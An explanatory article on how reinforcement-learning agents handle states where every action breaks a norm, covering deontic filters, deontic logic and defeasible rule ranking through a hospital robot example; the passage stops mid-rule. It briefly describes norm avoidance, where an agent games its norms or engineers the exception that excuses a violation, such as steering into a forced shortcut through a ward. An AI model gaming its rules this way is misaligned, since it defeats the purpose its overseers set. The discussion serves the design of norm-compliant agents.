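# When every action open to a learning agent violates some norm

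## What is a state in which every action violates a norm?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and over many attempts becomes more likely to choose actions that bring more reward. Rewarding an agent for doing a job well does not by itself make it act carefully or lawfully, so designers who want to use one on a road or in a hospital also give it norms, which are rules about what it must, may and must not do. One way to enforce norms is to filter out the actions that violate them and let the agent choose among the rest.

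A normative deadlock is a state in which every available action violates at least one norm. A filter that removes norm-violating actions would leave no options, but the agent still has to act. Doing nothing also counts as an action and may itself violate a norm.

### How a learning agent chooses

The usual model of the world around such an agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts:

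- the set S of states, the situations in which the agent can find itself;
- for each state s, the set A(s) of actions available there;
- the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- the reward R(s, a) that the agent receives for action a in state s.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, draws a small MDP in which one action has a 5% chance of moving the agent to another state and a 95% chance of leaving it where it is, so the agent chooses its action but does not always control the result.

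Norms are about things like people, wards and fire exits, which none of these four parts describes. A labelled MDP adds this information by attaching to each state the facts that are true in it. In Alcaraz's example, one state is labelled "dog", another "dog" and "cold", and a third has no label. A designer need not write out all the labels beforehand, because software can work them out from the agent's observations when the agent reaches a state. This helps when there are too many states to list.

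A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest total reward over time, where a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less with each step it is delayed. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is three steps away is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 now.

To find a good policy the agent estimates a Q-value, Q(s, a), for each action in each state: the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, corrects the estimate after every step:

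Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the state the agent reaches, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose a robot's Q-value for turning left is 4. It turns left, earns a reward of 1, and reaches a state where its best action has a Q-value of 10. With γ = 0.9, the experience gives a value of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. With α = 0.5, the estimate moves halfway there, from 4 to 7.

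The agent can do all this without knowing the probabilities P, but it has to explore, typically by acting at random some of the time, and the Q-values keep changing while it learns. The same calculation works for any other number the agent receives after each action. If that number counts violations instead of rewards, Q estimates the total future violations that follow from an action.

### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

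Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation and related ideas. In its notation, O p means "p is obligatory", F p means "p is forbidden" and P p means "p is permitted". In the usual treatment, one of these is enough to define the others. For example, F p means O not-p, and P p means that not-p is not obligatory. Most practical norms have a condition, which is written O(p | q), meaning "p is obligatory when q".

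Norms also need definitions. The law prohibits theft, but a robot's sensors may detect only that someone has left a shop with an unpaid item. A constitutive or "counts-as" norm links the observed act to the legal term, and it can include a condition. In Alcaraz's version, taking an item and leaving without paying counts as stealing it, unless the person is the store's manager.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) starts from two traffic rules: proceeding at a red light is forbidden, but turning right there is permitted if it is safe. A human driver sees at once that the permission is an exception to the prohibition. A program must be given a rule that turning right counts as proceeding, and another that defines safety, for instance that moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe. When the junction is clear, the turn counts as proceeding,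 so the prohibition applies, but the permission overrides it and the car may turn. If a cyclist is half a metre away, the turn counts as unsafe, so the permission no longer applies and the prohibition stands. This one manoeuvre requires four norms, and distance is only one of many possible conditions for safety.

A violation occurs when something is obligatory in a state but is not the case. This definition covers prohibitions, since prohibiting something makes its opposite obligatory. It also covers omissions, so an agent that has to buy milk commits a violation by not buying any. In Alcaraz's terms, a norm is "activated" when its condition holds and "defeated" when another norm makes an exception to it. An agent can violate a norm only if it is activated and not defeated, so the car that turns right at a clear junction has not violated any norm.

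### The deontic filter and the definition of deadlock

A deontic filter determines which actions the norms forbid in a state and removes them from the agent's options. For each action a in state s, it reads the state's labels, assumes that the agent takes a, and applies the counts-as norms to find what a amounts to. It then derives the obligations in force and compares them with the facts to get a set of violations, viol(s, a). The filter keeps the actions for which this set is empty, and the agent takes the one with the highest Q-value. The normative supervisor, which researchers at TU Wien built around a theorem prover, is a filter of this type.

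A state s is a normative deadlock when

viol(s, a) ≠ ∅ for every action a in A(s).

The definition concerns only the present step. An action that violates no norm now but makes a violation certain in five steps counts as compliant, so a state that offers such an action is not a deadlock, even if the agent can no longer avoid a later violation. A state is a deadlock if every action violates at least one norm, even if one action breaks a single minor norm and another breaks six serious ones.

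Whether a state is a deadlock depends on both the norms and the set of available actions, A(s). If locking a door removes the only compliant action, the state becomes a deadlock even though the norms have not changed.

Philosophers have a closely related idea, the moral dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* distinguishes obligation dilemmas, in which more than one feasible action is obligatory, from prohibition dilemmas, in which all feasible actions are forbidden. Sartre's student is in an obligation dilemma because he believes that he must join the Free French forces and must also stay with his mother. Sophie, in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, is in a prohibition dilemma because she has to decide which of her two children a camp guard will kill, and the guard will kill both if she refuses. The two types are nearly equivalent for an agent that can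 take only one action at a time. If two different actions are obligatory, taking either leaves the other undone and taking a third leaves both undone, so every action violates an obligation.

A deadlock need not be what philosophers call a genuine moral dilemma, in which neither demand overrides the other. In Plato's example, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone out of his mind. This is not a genuine dilemma, because most people agree that preventing harm matters more than returning the weapon. But a filter that contains both norms without ranking them would still flag each option as a violation.

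Designers can also punish violations during training instead of using a filter. Normative restraining bolts, which Neufeld et al. (2026) describe, tie numerical punishments to formally stated violation conditions. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld et al., 2025) presents a version that uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), with each norm as a separate objective for the agent to learn. Agents trained with either method still commit a violation when they reach a deadlock, whatever they have learned, so the designer has to decide which violation the training should favour.

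### Where deadlocks come from

The simplest cause of such a state is a direct conflict, in which one norm requires what another forbids. For example, a robot might have the norms "sound the horn when someone approaches" and "never sound the horn in a hospital". When someone approaches it in a hospital, it violates the second norm if it sounds the horn and the first if it doesn't.

Here the conflict comes from the norms themselves, not from the building's layout or the timing. The remedy is to rewrite them, either by adding an exception or by stating which norm takes priority. Neufeld gives the example of a driver who must not exceed the speed limit but ought to speed when taking a dying child to hospital. There is no reason to punish that driver, and giving the second norm priority produces the right result. Acting earlier does little good, because the conflict returns whenever both norms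 apply.

In a practical conflict, the norms don't contradict each other, but the agent can't obey all of them in its current situation. For example, suppose a robot must keep two metres away from patients and stay out of the storeroom. It can obey both norms in a wide corridor, but not at the end of a narrow one with a patient a metre away and only the storeroom door behind it.

In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) formally define φ and ψ as conflicting when both are obligatory but are not possible together. The conflict is direct when ψ is simply not-φ. They regard such conflicts as usual in everyday life and give the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that has to keep all the rooms clean and avoid damage to itself. Some of the messes people leave damage any robot that cleans them up.

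A consistent set of rules can still leave an agent with no permitted action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ruth Marcus called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which everyone can obey all of them in all circumstances. The robot's rules are consistent in this sense, because there could be a hospital with only wide corridors. Defence lawyers must keep a client's confidences and must also tell the court when the client commits perjury. These rules are consistent too, because there is a possible world without perjury, but a lawyer whose client has just lied on oath cannot obey both.

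Rewriting the norms can resolve a practical conflict if whoever writes them foresees the circumstances and can say which norm should give way. In circumstances nobody foresaw, the agent has to act earlier to avoid the conflict, for instance by keeping out of narrow corridors when patients are around.

A single norm can also produce a deadlock if every available action violates it. Suppose the robot must not be inside the sterile area, and a porter pushes it in by mistake. Every action open to the robot at that step, including driving out, takes place inside the area and so violates the norm.

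The wording of the norm often causes this problem. If the norm forbids entering the area but allows being in it, a robot already inside complies by driving out. It also complies by staying, so whoever writes the norm will want to add an order to leave. An obligation like this, which applies only once another has been violated, is called a contrary-to-duty obligation. Rewording the norm reduces the number of violations, but if the norm is meant to prevent contamination, only keeping the robot out does that. If the robot drove in by itself, it could have acted earlier to stay out.

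The last source is an earlier choice that leaves the agent with no permitted action. Neufeld describes a car whose route follows a road through private property that it must not enter. If a filter stops it at the boundary, the car has to turn back, which wastes time but violates no norm. But if the approach road is one-way and stopping on it is forbidden, the car has to trespass, drive against the traffic or obstruct the road.

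Each of these rules is sensible, and rewriting them is the wrong remedy. An exception for cars that have boxed themselves in would give every car a reason to box itself in, because any car that took the one-way street first could then lawfully take the short cut through private land. Alcaraz studies a related behaviour called norm avoidance, in which an agent games its norms much as agents sometimes game their rewards. In some of the test cases, the agent itself brings about the exception that defeats a norm.

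The car has to choose another road before it reaches the one-way street. A filter added after training cannot make it do that. At the last junction both turns comply with every norm, so the filter removes neither. The car then takes the turn with the higher Q-value, which is the shorter way through private land because the car learned its Q-values without the norms. Neufeld concludes that information about compliance has to enter the learning itself.

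The sources overlap, since a car in the trap is also in a practical conflict and differs only in how it got there. Writers disagree about whether that difference should affect what the agent does next. Neufeld suggests that an agent might deserve no punishment for a conflict outside its control, but some punishment for any action it takes in a conflict of its own making, and leaves open how to tell the cases apart. Philosophers make the same distinction between self-imposed dilemmas, such as making two promises known to be incompatible, and dilemmas that the world imposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some think that a self-imposed dilemma doesn't count against a moral theory. Others, including Thomas Hill, answer that morality has to tell people how to act rightly from now on, whatever they did before.

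In an MDP, the state doesn't record how the learning agent got there unless the designer includes that information. An agent whose policy depends only on the current state will therefore treat a deadlock it created the same way as one it reached through no fault of its own. Kasenberg and Scheutz also allow policies that depend on the whole history of states and actions. These could treat the two cases differently, but finding such a policy means solving a much larger problem.

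### A hospital robot at a junction

One small example is enough to compare the possible responses. A delivery robot in a hospital stands at a junction in a corridor, and a person is coming towards it. It has four norms:

- H: do not touch a person.
- P: do not enter the ward.
- B: do not block the fire exit.
- N: make no noise.

The robot can reverse, cross or wait. If it reverses, it brushes against the person. If it crosses, it goes through the ward and makes a noise. If it waits, it stands in front of the fire exit and must stay there for three steps, until the person has passed. The task reward covers only the delivery, over the whole course of the action. After any of these actions, the robot can continue without further violations.

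| Action | H (touch) | P (ward) | B (fire exit) | N (noise) | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Cross | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 1 in each of 3 steps | 0 | 1 |

Every row contains a violation, so the junction is a normative deadlock. The conflict is practical, since the robot can obey all four norms at once in an empty corridor. Even at the junction, it can obey any two of them together. Waiting satisfies H and P, crossing satisfies H and B, and reversing satisfies P and B. Each pair that includes N can also be satisfied. Checking the norms two at a time, with the definition that Kasenberg and Scheutz use, would therefore find no conflict. The deadlock appears only when H, B and at least one of the other two norms are in force together.

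This also affects which changes to the norms would help. Deleting H would allow the robot to reverse, and deleting B would allow it to wait. Deleting only P or only N would not allow it to cross, because crossing would still make a noise without P and would still put the robot in the ward without N.

### What an answer has to provide

A response to deadlocks has to select an action in every deadlock, including those nobody foresaw. Moral philosophers make a similar demand of their theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory can fail to guide action by recommending incompatible actions or by recommending none. A filter that returns an empty list fails in the second way. If a theory allows that two actions are equally right, a person may do either, but a program still needs a way to pick one.

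The choice should also have a reason that someone can state and others can dispute. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that an agent's norms must be communicable, because justifying an action in response to blame requires referring to norms explicitly. A fire officer who asks why the robot stood in front of the exit will not be satisfied to hear that waiting had the highest Q-value. Alcaraz similarly objects that if a system learns its norms from penalties alone, nobody can say with confidence whether it favours some norms over others when they conflict. Regulation such as the European AI Act makes this uncertainty harder to accept because it puts more weight on transparency.

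Finally, the choice should stay the same unless the facts of the situation, the available actions or the norms change. It should not depend on the order in which the designer typed the norms, or on a tiny change in a learned value. Suppose that a robot decides whether to wait at a junction or cross it by comparing the two actions' Q-values, which are 2.001 and 2.000. One more round of training may reverse their order, and with it the robot's behaviour, although the corridor, the person and the rules have not changed. Nurses can get used to a robot that always waits at the junction, and probably to one that always crosses, but they cannot plan around one that waits one day and crosses the next.

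## Can obligations conflict, and what does logic say when they do?

A deontic filter derives obligations by applying a logic to the norms and the facts. Most introductions to the subject begin with standard deontic logic, which assumes that obligations never conflict, but at the hospital junction they do. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether to give up this assumption or deny that such cases are real conflicts, and the choice affects what a robot learns.

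The logic is easier to follow in a smaller version of the junction, where a trolley behind the robot stops it from reversing and we ignore the noise for now. The robot must stay out of the ward (a) and keep the fire exit clear (b). If it crosses, it does b but not a, and if it waits, it does a but not b.

### Why standard deontic logic excludes dilemmas

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* explains, the standard system interprets obligation through possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Some of these worlds are acceptable, and O a means that a is true in all of them. The system assumes that there is always at least one acceptable world. Two principles follow:

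- Agglomeration: if O a and O b, then O(a and b). If a is true in every acceptable world and so is b, then both are true in every acceptable world.
- No conflicts: if O a, then not O(not-a). Otherwise some acceptable world would contain both a and not-a.

The best-known argument against dilemmas combines agglomeration with the principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has an obligation to do the impossible. At the small junction it goes like this:

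1. The robot ought to stay out of the ward: O a.
2. It ought to keep the fire exit clear: O b.
3. It cannot do both.
4. By agglomeration, lines 1 and 2 give O(a and b).
5. Since "ought" implies "can", the robot can do both.
6. Line 5 contradicts line 3.

At the full junction, the robot can obey any two of its four norms but not all four. The argument is the same there, except that agglomeration must be applied more times.

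A second argument uses neither of these principles. It assumes that if one act is obligatory and makes another unavoidable, the other is obligatory too. At the small junction, the robot ought to keep the exit clear and can do so only by entering the ward, so it ought to enter the ward. But it also ought to stay out, so the practical conflict has become a direct one, which the no-conflicts principle rules out.

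The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral dilemmas describes this second argument as harder to escape, although most of the debate has been about the first. The no-conflicts principle follows from two ideas that few people want to give up: whatever is obligatory is permitted, and whatever is permitted is not forbidden. E. J. Lemmon, who believed that moral dilemmas exist, thought that a deontic logic without the principle would contain only truisms and paradoxes.

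People who accept dilemmas therefore usually reject the other premise, that if an act is obligatory, so is anything it makes unavoidable. They also have reasons to reject it that don't depend on dilemmas. For example, suppose Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed. Jones can't help a robbery victim unless there was a robbery, so the premise implies that the robbery was obligatory too, which nobody accepts.

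### Deontic explosion

The obvious repair is to delete the no-conflicts principle and keep the rest of the logic. This fails, because the remaining rules then make everything obligatory. Logicians call the result deontic explosion. Take the robot that must sound its horn when someone approaches (h) and must never sound it in a hospital:

1. O h and O(not-h).
2. By agglomeration, O(h and not-h).
3. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so "h and not-h" implies q, whatever q is.
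4. By the rule of inheritance, anything that follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. So O q.

Here q could be "the robot drives into the wall" or "the robot does not drive into the wall". The same steps work for a practical conflict once the program can also reason from the building's layout, which makes it impossible to obey all the norms together.

Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson independently devised versions of deontic logic that show the problem in another way. Kanger's version has a statement d, "all normative demands are met", and defines O p as "necessarily, if d, then p". One of its axioms is that d is possible. If the possibilities are the actions open to the robot, this axiom means that at least one of them violates nothing, and a normative deadlock is a state in which the axiom is false. Without the axiom, "if d, then p" holds for every p in a deadlock because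 d never holds there, so everything is again obligatory.

A filter built on such a logic would give useless output at the full junction. Four facts matter there: whether the robot touches the person, enters the ward, blocks the exit and makes a noise. Explosion produces an obligation for each of them and another against it. Every action violates exactly one of each pair, so reversing, crossing and waiting all have four violations. Without explosion, the filter would still remove all three actions, but it could report that reversing violates only H and that crossing violates both P and N. The robot needs this information to choose the least bad action.

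Keeping the no-conflicts principle doesn't help either. The program then has contradictory premises, from which a theorem prover can derive both "crossing is permitted" and "crossing is not permitted". The answer may depend on which query the filter runs first.

Few specialists would now build a filter on standard deontic logic. The survey chapter *Deontic Logic* calls the name a misnomer, since the field no longer treats the system as its standard. The normative supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, in which one rule can defeat another.

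### Which principle to give up

Lemmon (1962) and Roger Trigg (1971) took dilemmas as counterexamples to the principle that "ought" implies "can". On their view, the robot has an obligation to both stay out of the ward and keep the exit clear, and it will fail to meet it. Rejecting the principle removes the contradiction in the first argument, but the combined obligation gives the robot no guidance, since crossing and waiting both violate it. Rejecting the principle also doesn't prevent explosion, because the derivation of explosion doesn't use it.

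Bernard Williams (1965) and Bas van Fraassen (1973) rejected agglomeration. On their view, the robot ought to stay out of the ward and it ought to keep the exit clear, but it has no obligation to do both. Rejecting agglomeration blocks both the first argument and explosion, but it also blocks a lot of ordinary reasoning. Suppose you have promised Jones to meet him and promised Smith not to. You also ought to visit Tom, and if you visit Tom, you ought to give him a letter. Clearly you ought to give Tom the letter, whatever you do about Jones, but you can't reach that conclusion without agglomeration, because you have to combine the last two obligations.

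A natural compromise is to combine obligations only when they are consistent with each other. Giordani (2020) points out that restricted principles of this kind still lead to explosion. Take the horn again:

1. From O h, inheritance gives O(h or q).
2. "h or q" is consistent with not-h, so the restricted rule allows O((h or q) and not-h).
3. If either h or q is true and h is false, q must be true. So O q.

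The trouble comes from weakening an obligation first and combining it with others afterwards. Van Fraassen avoided this by considering which of the original norms each possible outcome fulfils. On his account, something is obligatory if it holds in some outcome and no outcome without it fulfils all the norms that the first one does. At the small junction, O a holds because waiting fulfils the ward norm and the only outcome in which the robot enters the ward does not. O b holds by the same reasoning, but O(a and b) does not, because no available outcome contains both.

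Some logicians instead drop or weaken inheritance, and others use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Both approaches also lose the conclusion about Tom's letter, and the second has to change the meaning of "not" as well. Newer adaptive logics keep the standard rules by default and suspend them only for the obligations that are in conflict.

All these repairs accept that obligations conflict. Opponents of dilemmas, such as Earl Conee (1982), keep the principles and conclude that at most one of the two obligations was real. Alan Donagan (1977) held that moral rules are absolute but contain unstated conditions, so a rule that seems to have an exception doesn't apply in that case. Other opponents follow W. D. Ross in distinguishing a prima facie obligation, which counts in favour of an act but can be outweighed, from an obligation all things considered.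 If your child is choking, your promise to meet someone for lunch still counts in favour of going, but you ought to drive to the hospital.

This works well when one obligation clearly matters more. However, a designer who follows Donagan has to write the unstated conditions into the program, including those for situations nobody has thought of. Sophie's case is harder because both obligations come from the same rule, and a rule cannot override itself. Opponents say that her only obligation is to save one child or the other. *Moral conflict and its structure* (Brink, 1994) defends the general view that in every insoluble conflict, the agent's only obligation is to satisfy one or other of the prima facie obligations.

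Ruth Marcus (1980) accepted that obligations can conflict but denied that this shows the rules are inconsistent, because everyone could obey them all in some possible world. Kanger's axiom that all demands can be met is then true if we consider every possible hospital, and false if we consider only what the robot can do now.

Marcus also concluded that, because failing either obligation in a dilemma is a real failure, people ought to arrange their lives and institutions so that dilemmas seldom arise. For example, the hospital could widen the corridor or have the robot check for people before it sets out.

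### Horty's two readings of a conflict

The philosopher John Horty developed van Fraassen's approach with tools from default reasoning, the study of rules that hold unless something defeats them. His book *Reasons as Defaults* offers two ways to derive obligations from conflicting reasons. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, these correspond roughly to the "credulous" and "sceptical" approaches to default reasoning.

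When no norm has priority, the conflict and disjunctive readings both start from the largest sets of norms that the agent can obey together. A set is "largest" if adding any other norm would make it impossible to obey them all. Something is obligatory on the conflict reading if it follows from at least one of these sets, whereas on the disjunctive reading it must follow from all of them.

At the small junction there are two such sets, one containing only the ward norm and the other only the exit norm.

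| | Conflict reading | Disjunctive reading |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of the ward | Obligatory | Not obligatory by itself |
| Keep the exit clear | Obligatory | Not obligatory by itself |
| Do both | Not obligatory | Not obligatory |
| Do at least one | Obligatory | Obligatory |
| Crossing | Violates the ward norm | Permitted |
| Waiting | Violates the exit norm | Permitted |

Both readings avoid explosion and give the right answer about Tom's letter. The obligations concerning Tom belong to both of the largest sets, because you can keep them whichever promise you break.

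At the full junction, the robot can obey P, B and N by reversing, H and B by crossing, or H, P and N by waiting. None of these sets contains another, so all three count as largest. On the conflict reading, all four norms remain in force. On the disjunctive reading, no norm binds by itself, because each is missing from one of the sets. The robot only has to choose one set and obey every norm in it.

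That still rules out reversing while sounding the horn, because the robot would obey only P and B when it could have obeyed N as well. But because the method doesn't count violations, crossing is as acceptable as reversing, even though crossing breaks two norms and reversing breaks one. Neither reading determines which of the three actions the robot should take.

The disjunctive reading is most convincing when the conflict is between good things to do. If you can afford to support only one charity, hardly anyone thinks you do wrong by neglecting the others. Some philosophers find the reading less plausible when every option is forbidden, and the robot's four norms are all prohibitions. A patient the robot has bumped into may not accept that touching her was permitted because the alternatives were also forbidden.

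### Should the robot's record show a violation?

The choice of reading determines whether a learning agent is penalized for a forced act. Suppose the robot can make its delivery by a short corridor, for a task reward of 10, or by a long one, for a reward of 8. In 30% of trips through the short corridor, it meets someone and ends up at the small junction, where it crosses the ward and still earns its full reward. The long corridor has no such problem. Each violation carries a penalty of 10, and there is no discounting.

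The conflict reading treats crossing as a violation, so the short corridor is worth 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 7 on average, and the robot learns to take the long one. The disjunctive reading permits crossing without penalty, so the short corridor is worth 10. The robot therefore keeps using it and drives through the ward on three trips out of ten.

The penalty affects which corridor the robot chooses, when it can still avoid the conflict. A designer who agrees with Marcus that agents should avoid dilemmas therefore has a reason to record the forced act as a violation. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner, which adds up weighted violations, records it this way. The penalty doesn't help the robot decide what to do at the junction, because if crossing and waiting carry the same penalty, subtracting it from both leaves their order unchanged.

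Treating forced acts as permitted also encourages the norm avoidance that Alcaraz describes. The robot could drive to the junction when someone was coming, so that a short cut through the ward would count as forced and therefore be permitted.

The conflict reading also has drawbacks. A robot that couldn't have foreseen the conflict gets the same penalty as one that drove into it carelessly, a problem Neufeld raises. If every route may lead to a deadlock and the penalty is high, the robot may also learn not to make deliveries. With a penalty of 50, for example, the short corridor has an expected value of 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −5. If the long corridor is closed, a robot that gets 0 for staying in its charging bay will stay there.

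### The argument from moral residue

People who have faced a dilemma often feel guilty whatever they did, and some philosophers take this "moral residue" as evidence that both obligations were real. Sartre's student will feel remorse about leaving his mother if he joins the Free French, and about not fighting if he stays with her. According to the argument, whose best-known defenders are Williams and Marcus, his remorse would be appropriate in either case, and because remorse is appropriate only for someone who has done wrong, he does wrong whatever he chooses.

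One objection is that the argument assumes its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this objection to Conee and to McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*. Everyone agrees that the student should feel bad, but he might feel regret, which, unlike remorse, doesn't involve believing that one has done wrong. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will deeply regret the pain she causes, though she has done nothing wrong. Insisting that the student should feel remorse rather than regret already assumes that he faced a genuine dilemma.

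Critics also question whether guilt, apology and compensation are appropriate only after wrongdoing. Someone who breaks a minor promise in order to help a person in need still owes the promisee something. A coach who rightly picks Agnes over Belinda for the team may encourage and advise Belinda, although there was no conflict of obligations. A careful driver who kills a child he could not have seen will probably feel guilty, and we would find it strange if he felt nothing. The essay *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) also accepts that breaking an obligation can leave a duty to explain, apologise or compensate even when breaking it was not wrong.

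These objections seem right insofar as residue alone cannot prove that a dilemma is genuine. The feelings matter little for a delivery robot, but the duties that remain afterwards can be written as norms. A hospital could require the robot to notify the nurses whenever it has driven through the ward. If the designer writes this as a contrary-to-duty obligation, which is triggered by a violation, it will work on the conflict reading. On the disjunctive reading there was no violation, so the robot would not notify the nurses. The designer can prevent this by attaching the duty to entering the ward, whether or not the entry counts as a violation.

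## Can one norm override another, so that nothing is violated?

For the driver taking a dying child to hospital, a more important norm overrides the speed limit. If a filter can apply overrides like this, some apparent deadlocks disappear, because an action that only the overridden norm forbade becomes compliant.

The normative supervisor reasons in this way by means of defeasible deontic logic, whose conclusions hold unless something defeats them.

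### Rules, defeaters and superiority

Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, describe a version of the logic that covers permissions as well as obligations. A program starts from facts, such as "the car is in the city", and applies rules to them:

- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions. For example, an ambulance is a vehicle.
- A defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless something defeats it. For example, if you send an order, you have to pay.
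- A defeater (⇝) can block a conclusion but can't support one. For example, a shop may release its premium customers from the duty to pay within seven days. This doesn't oblige them to pay late.

The superiority relation (>) specifies which of two contradictory rules is stronger. If r2 > r1 and the conditions of both rules hold, r2 defeats r1. The letter on a rule's arrow shows what the rule produces, so a rule with ⇒O produces an obligation.

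Defeaters are a good way to write permissions. Suppose the law forbids U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign allows them. If a designer writes the sign as an obligation to turn and ranks it above the prohibition, every driver who sees the sign has to make a U-turn. Writing it as a defeater instead lets drivers turn or carry on.

### How a program proves an obligation

Unless the facts already include an obligation, the program has to derive it from the rules. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe such a proof as an argument in three phases. To prove O q, the program must:

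1. find an obligation rule for q whose conditions all hold;
2. find every rule for not-q;
3. show, for each of these opposing rules, either that its conditions don't hold or that a stronger rule for q applies. If the opposing rule is a defeater or a permission, the stronger rule must be an obligation rule.

If the program establishes that no such proof exists, it has refuted O q. This shows that q is not obligatory, but not that q is forbidden.

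The speeding driver's case needs two rules and a ranking:

- r1: city ⇒O not-speed
- r2: emergency ⇒O speed
- r2 > r1

The facts are "city" and "emergency", so the conditions of both rules hold. To prove O(speed), the program starts from r2. The only opposing rule is r1, which r2 defeats, so speeding is obligatory. To prove O(not-speed), the program starts from r1. The proof fails because no rule against speeding is stronger than r2, the opposing rule.

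The driver who speeds fulfills the only obligation the program can prove, so she violates nothing. If she kept to the speed limit, she would violate r2.

Someone can turn r2 into a defeater if they think the driver may speed but doesn't have to. The program can then prove neither obligation. This works even without the ranking, because a defeater whose conditions hold blocks the opposite obligation unless a stronger obligation rule defeats it.

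Defeasible rules and defeaters can also express exceptions to exceptions, as *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) points out. For example, a third rule could forbid speeding outside a school even in an emergency:

- r3: school ⇒O not-speed
- r3 > r2

Outside a school, the program can again prove O(not-speed). The proof can start from r1, because r3 defeats the opposing rule r2. One rule can support an obligation while a different rule defends it.

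According to Neufeld and colleagues, the time these proofs take grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set, so a filter can run them before every action.

### Contradictory rules without a ranking

The logic gives a strange result when nobody has said which of two contradictory rules is stronger. Take the robot whose two norms about its horn contradict each other:

- h1: person ⇒O horn
- h2: hospital ⇒O not-horn

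When someone approaches in a hospital, the conditions of both rules hold. The program can't prove O(horn) from h1 because h2 opposes it, and it can't prove O(not-horn) from h2 because h1 opposes that. Nothing defeats either rule, so the program refutes both obligations. The filter then finds no violation in sounding the horn or in staying quiet, so it doesn't classify the state as a deadlock.

Governatori and colleagues give a similar example, in which one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park and another requires them to enter in an emergency. If neither rule is stronger, the logic makes both entering and staying out "weakly" permitted, which means only that the program can't prove that either is prohibited. A "strong" permission comes from a norm that explicitly permits the action.

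This caution is deliberate. Governatori and colleagues prove that nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden, as long as the facts contain no contradictory obligations and the superiority relation has no cycles. This prevents deontic explosion. Neither of the conflicting norms binds by itself, as on Horty's disjunctive reading.

For a filter, however, the result is dangerous, because the filter treats a hospital with two contradictory norms about horns the same as a hospital with none. The robot then chooses by its Q-values. If the horn clears people out of the way and speeds up deliveries, the robot will sound it in every corridor without being penalized, and nobody will get a report of a violation.

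The ranking alone determines how many violations the filter finds:

| Ranking | Sound the horn | Stay quiet |
|---|---|---|
| None | No violation | No violation |
| h1 > h2 | No violation | Violation |
| h2 > h1 | Violation | No violation |
| Both h1 > h2 and h2 > h1 | Violation | Violation |

The last row shows a cycle, which could arise if two designers each ranked their own rule first. Under the proof conditions, each rule then defeats the other, so both obligations are provable and the deadlock reappears.

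A designer can guard against the missing ranking. The supervisor's theorem prover, SPINdle, logs whether each rule was applicable, discarded or defeated. A filter could search for pairs of contradictory obligation rules whose conditions both hold but which have no ranking between them, and report each pair. People could then decide which rule should be stronger.

Whether one norm overrides another may depend on the circumstances. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) discusses Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround*, in which a robot called Speedy has to obey orders and protect itself. Obedience normally comes first. But Speedy was expensive to build, which strengthens the law of self-protection, and its orders to fetch selenium from a dangerous place were inadequate, which weakens the law of obedience. The two laws balance, and Speedy circles the selenium endlessly.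 It stops only when a man puts himself in mortal danger, because the law against letting humans come to harm then applies.

In defeasible deontic logic, the ranking between two rules is the same in every state. A designer who wants it to vary has to write separate rules, for example one for urgent orders and one for casual orders, and rank each against self-protection. If the designer leaves them unranked, the filter will allow the robot either to approach the selenium or to stay away.

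### Why ranking the norms doesn't help at the hospital junction

The superiority relation compares only rules with contradictory conclusions, as *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012) explains. The four norms of the hospital robot don't contradict each other:

- h: ⇒O not-touch
- p: ⇒O not-ward
- b: ⇒O not-block
- n: ⇒O not-noise

Suppose the hospital ranks them h > p > b > n. To prove O(not-block), the program starts from b and looks for rules that require the robot to block the exit. There are none, so the proof succeeds without using the ranking. The other three proofs work the same way. All four obligations stand, and reversing, crossing and waiting lead to the same violations as before.

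The supervisor's developers concede that superiority can't settle practical conflicts, even when one norm has a higher priority. They suggest that weighting violations might settle them.

A designer could deliberately contradict b by adding a higher-ranked rule that the robot must block the fire exit when a person approaches at this junction. Waiting would then be compliant. But the robot would violate the new rule if it found a harmless way to keep the exit clear.

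An explicit exception avoids this. The hospital can decide that B does not apply while the robot is giving way to a person:

- c: person within two metres, robot standing still → giving-way
- e: giving-way ⇝ block

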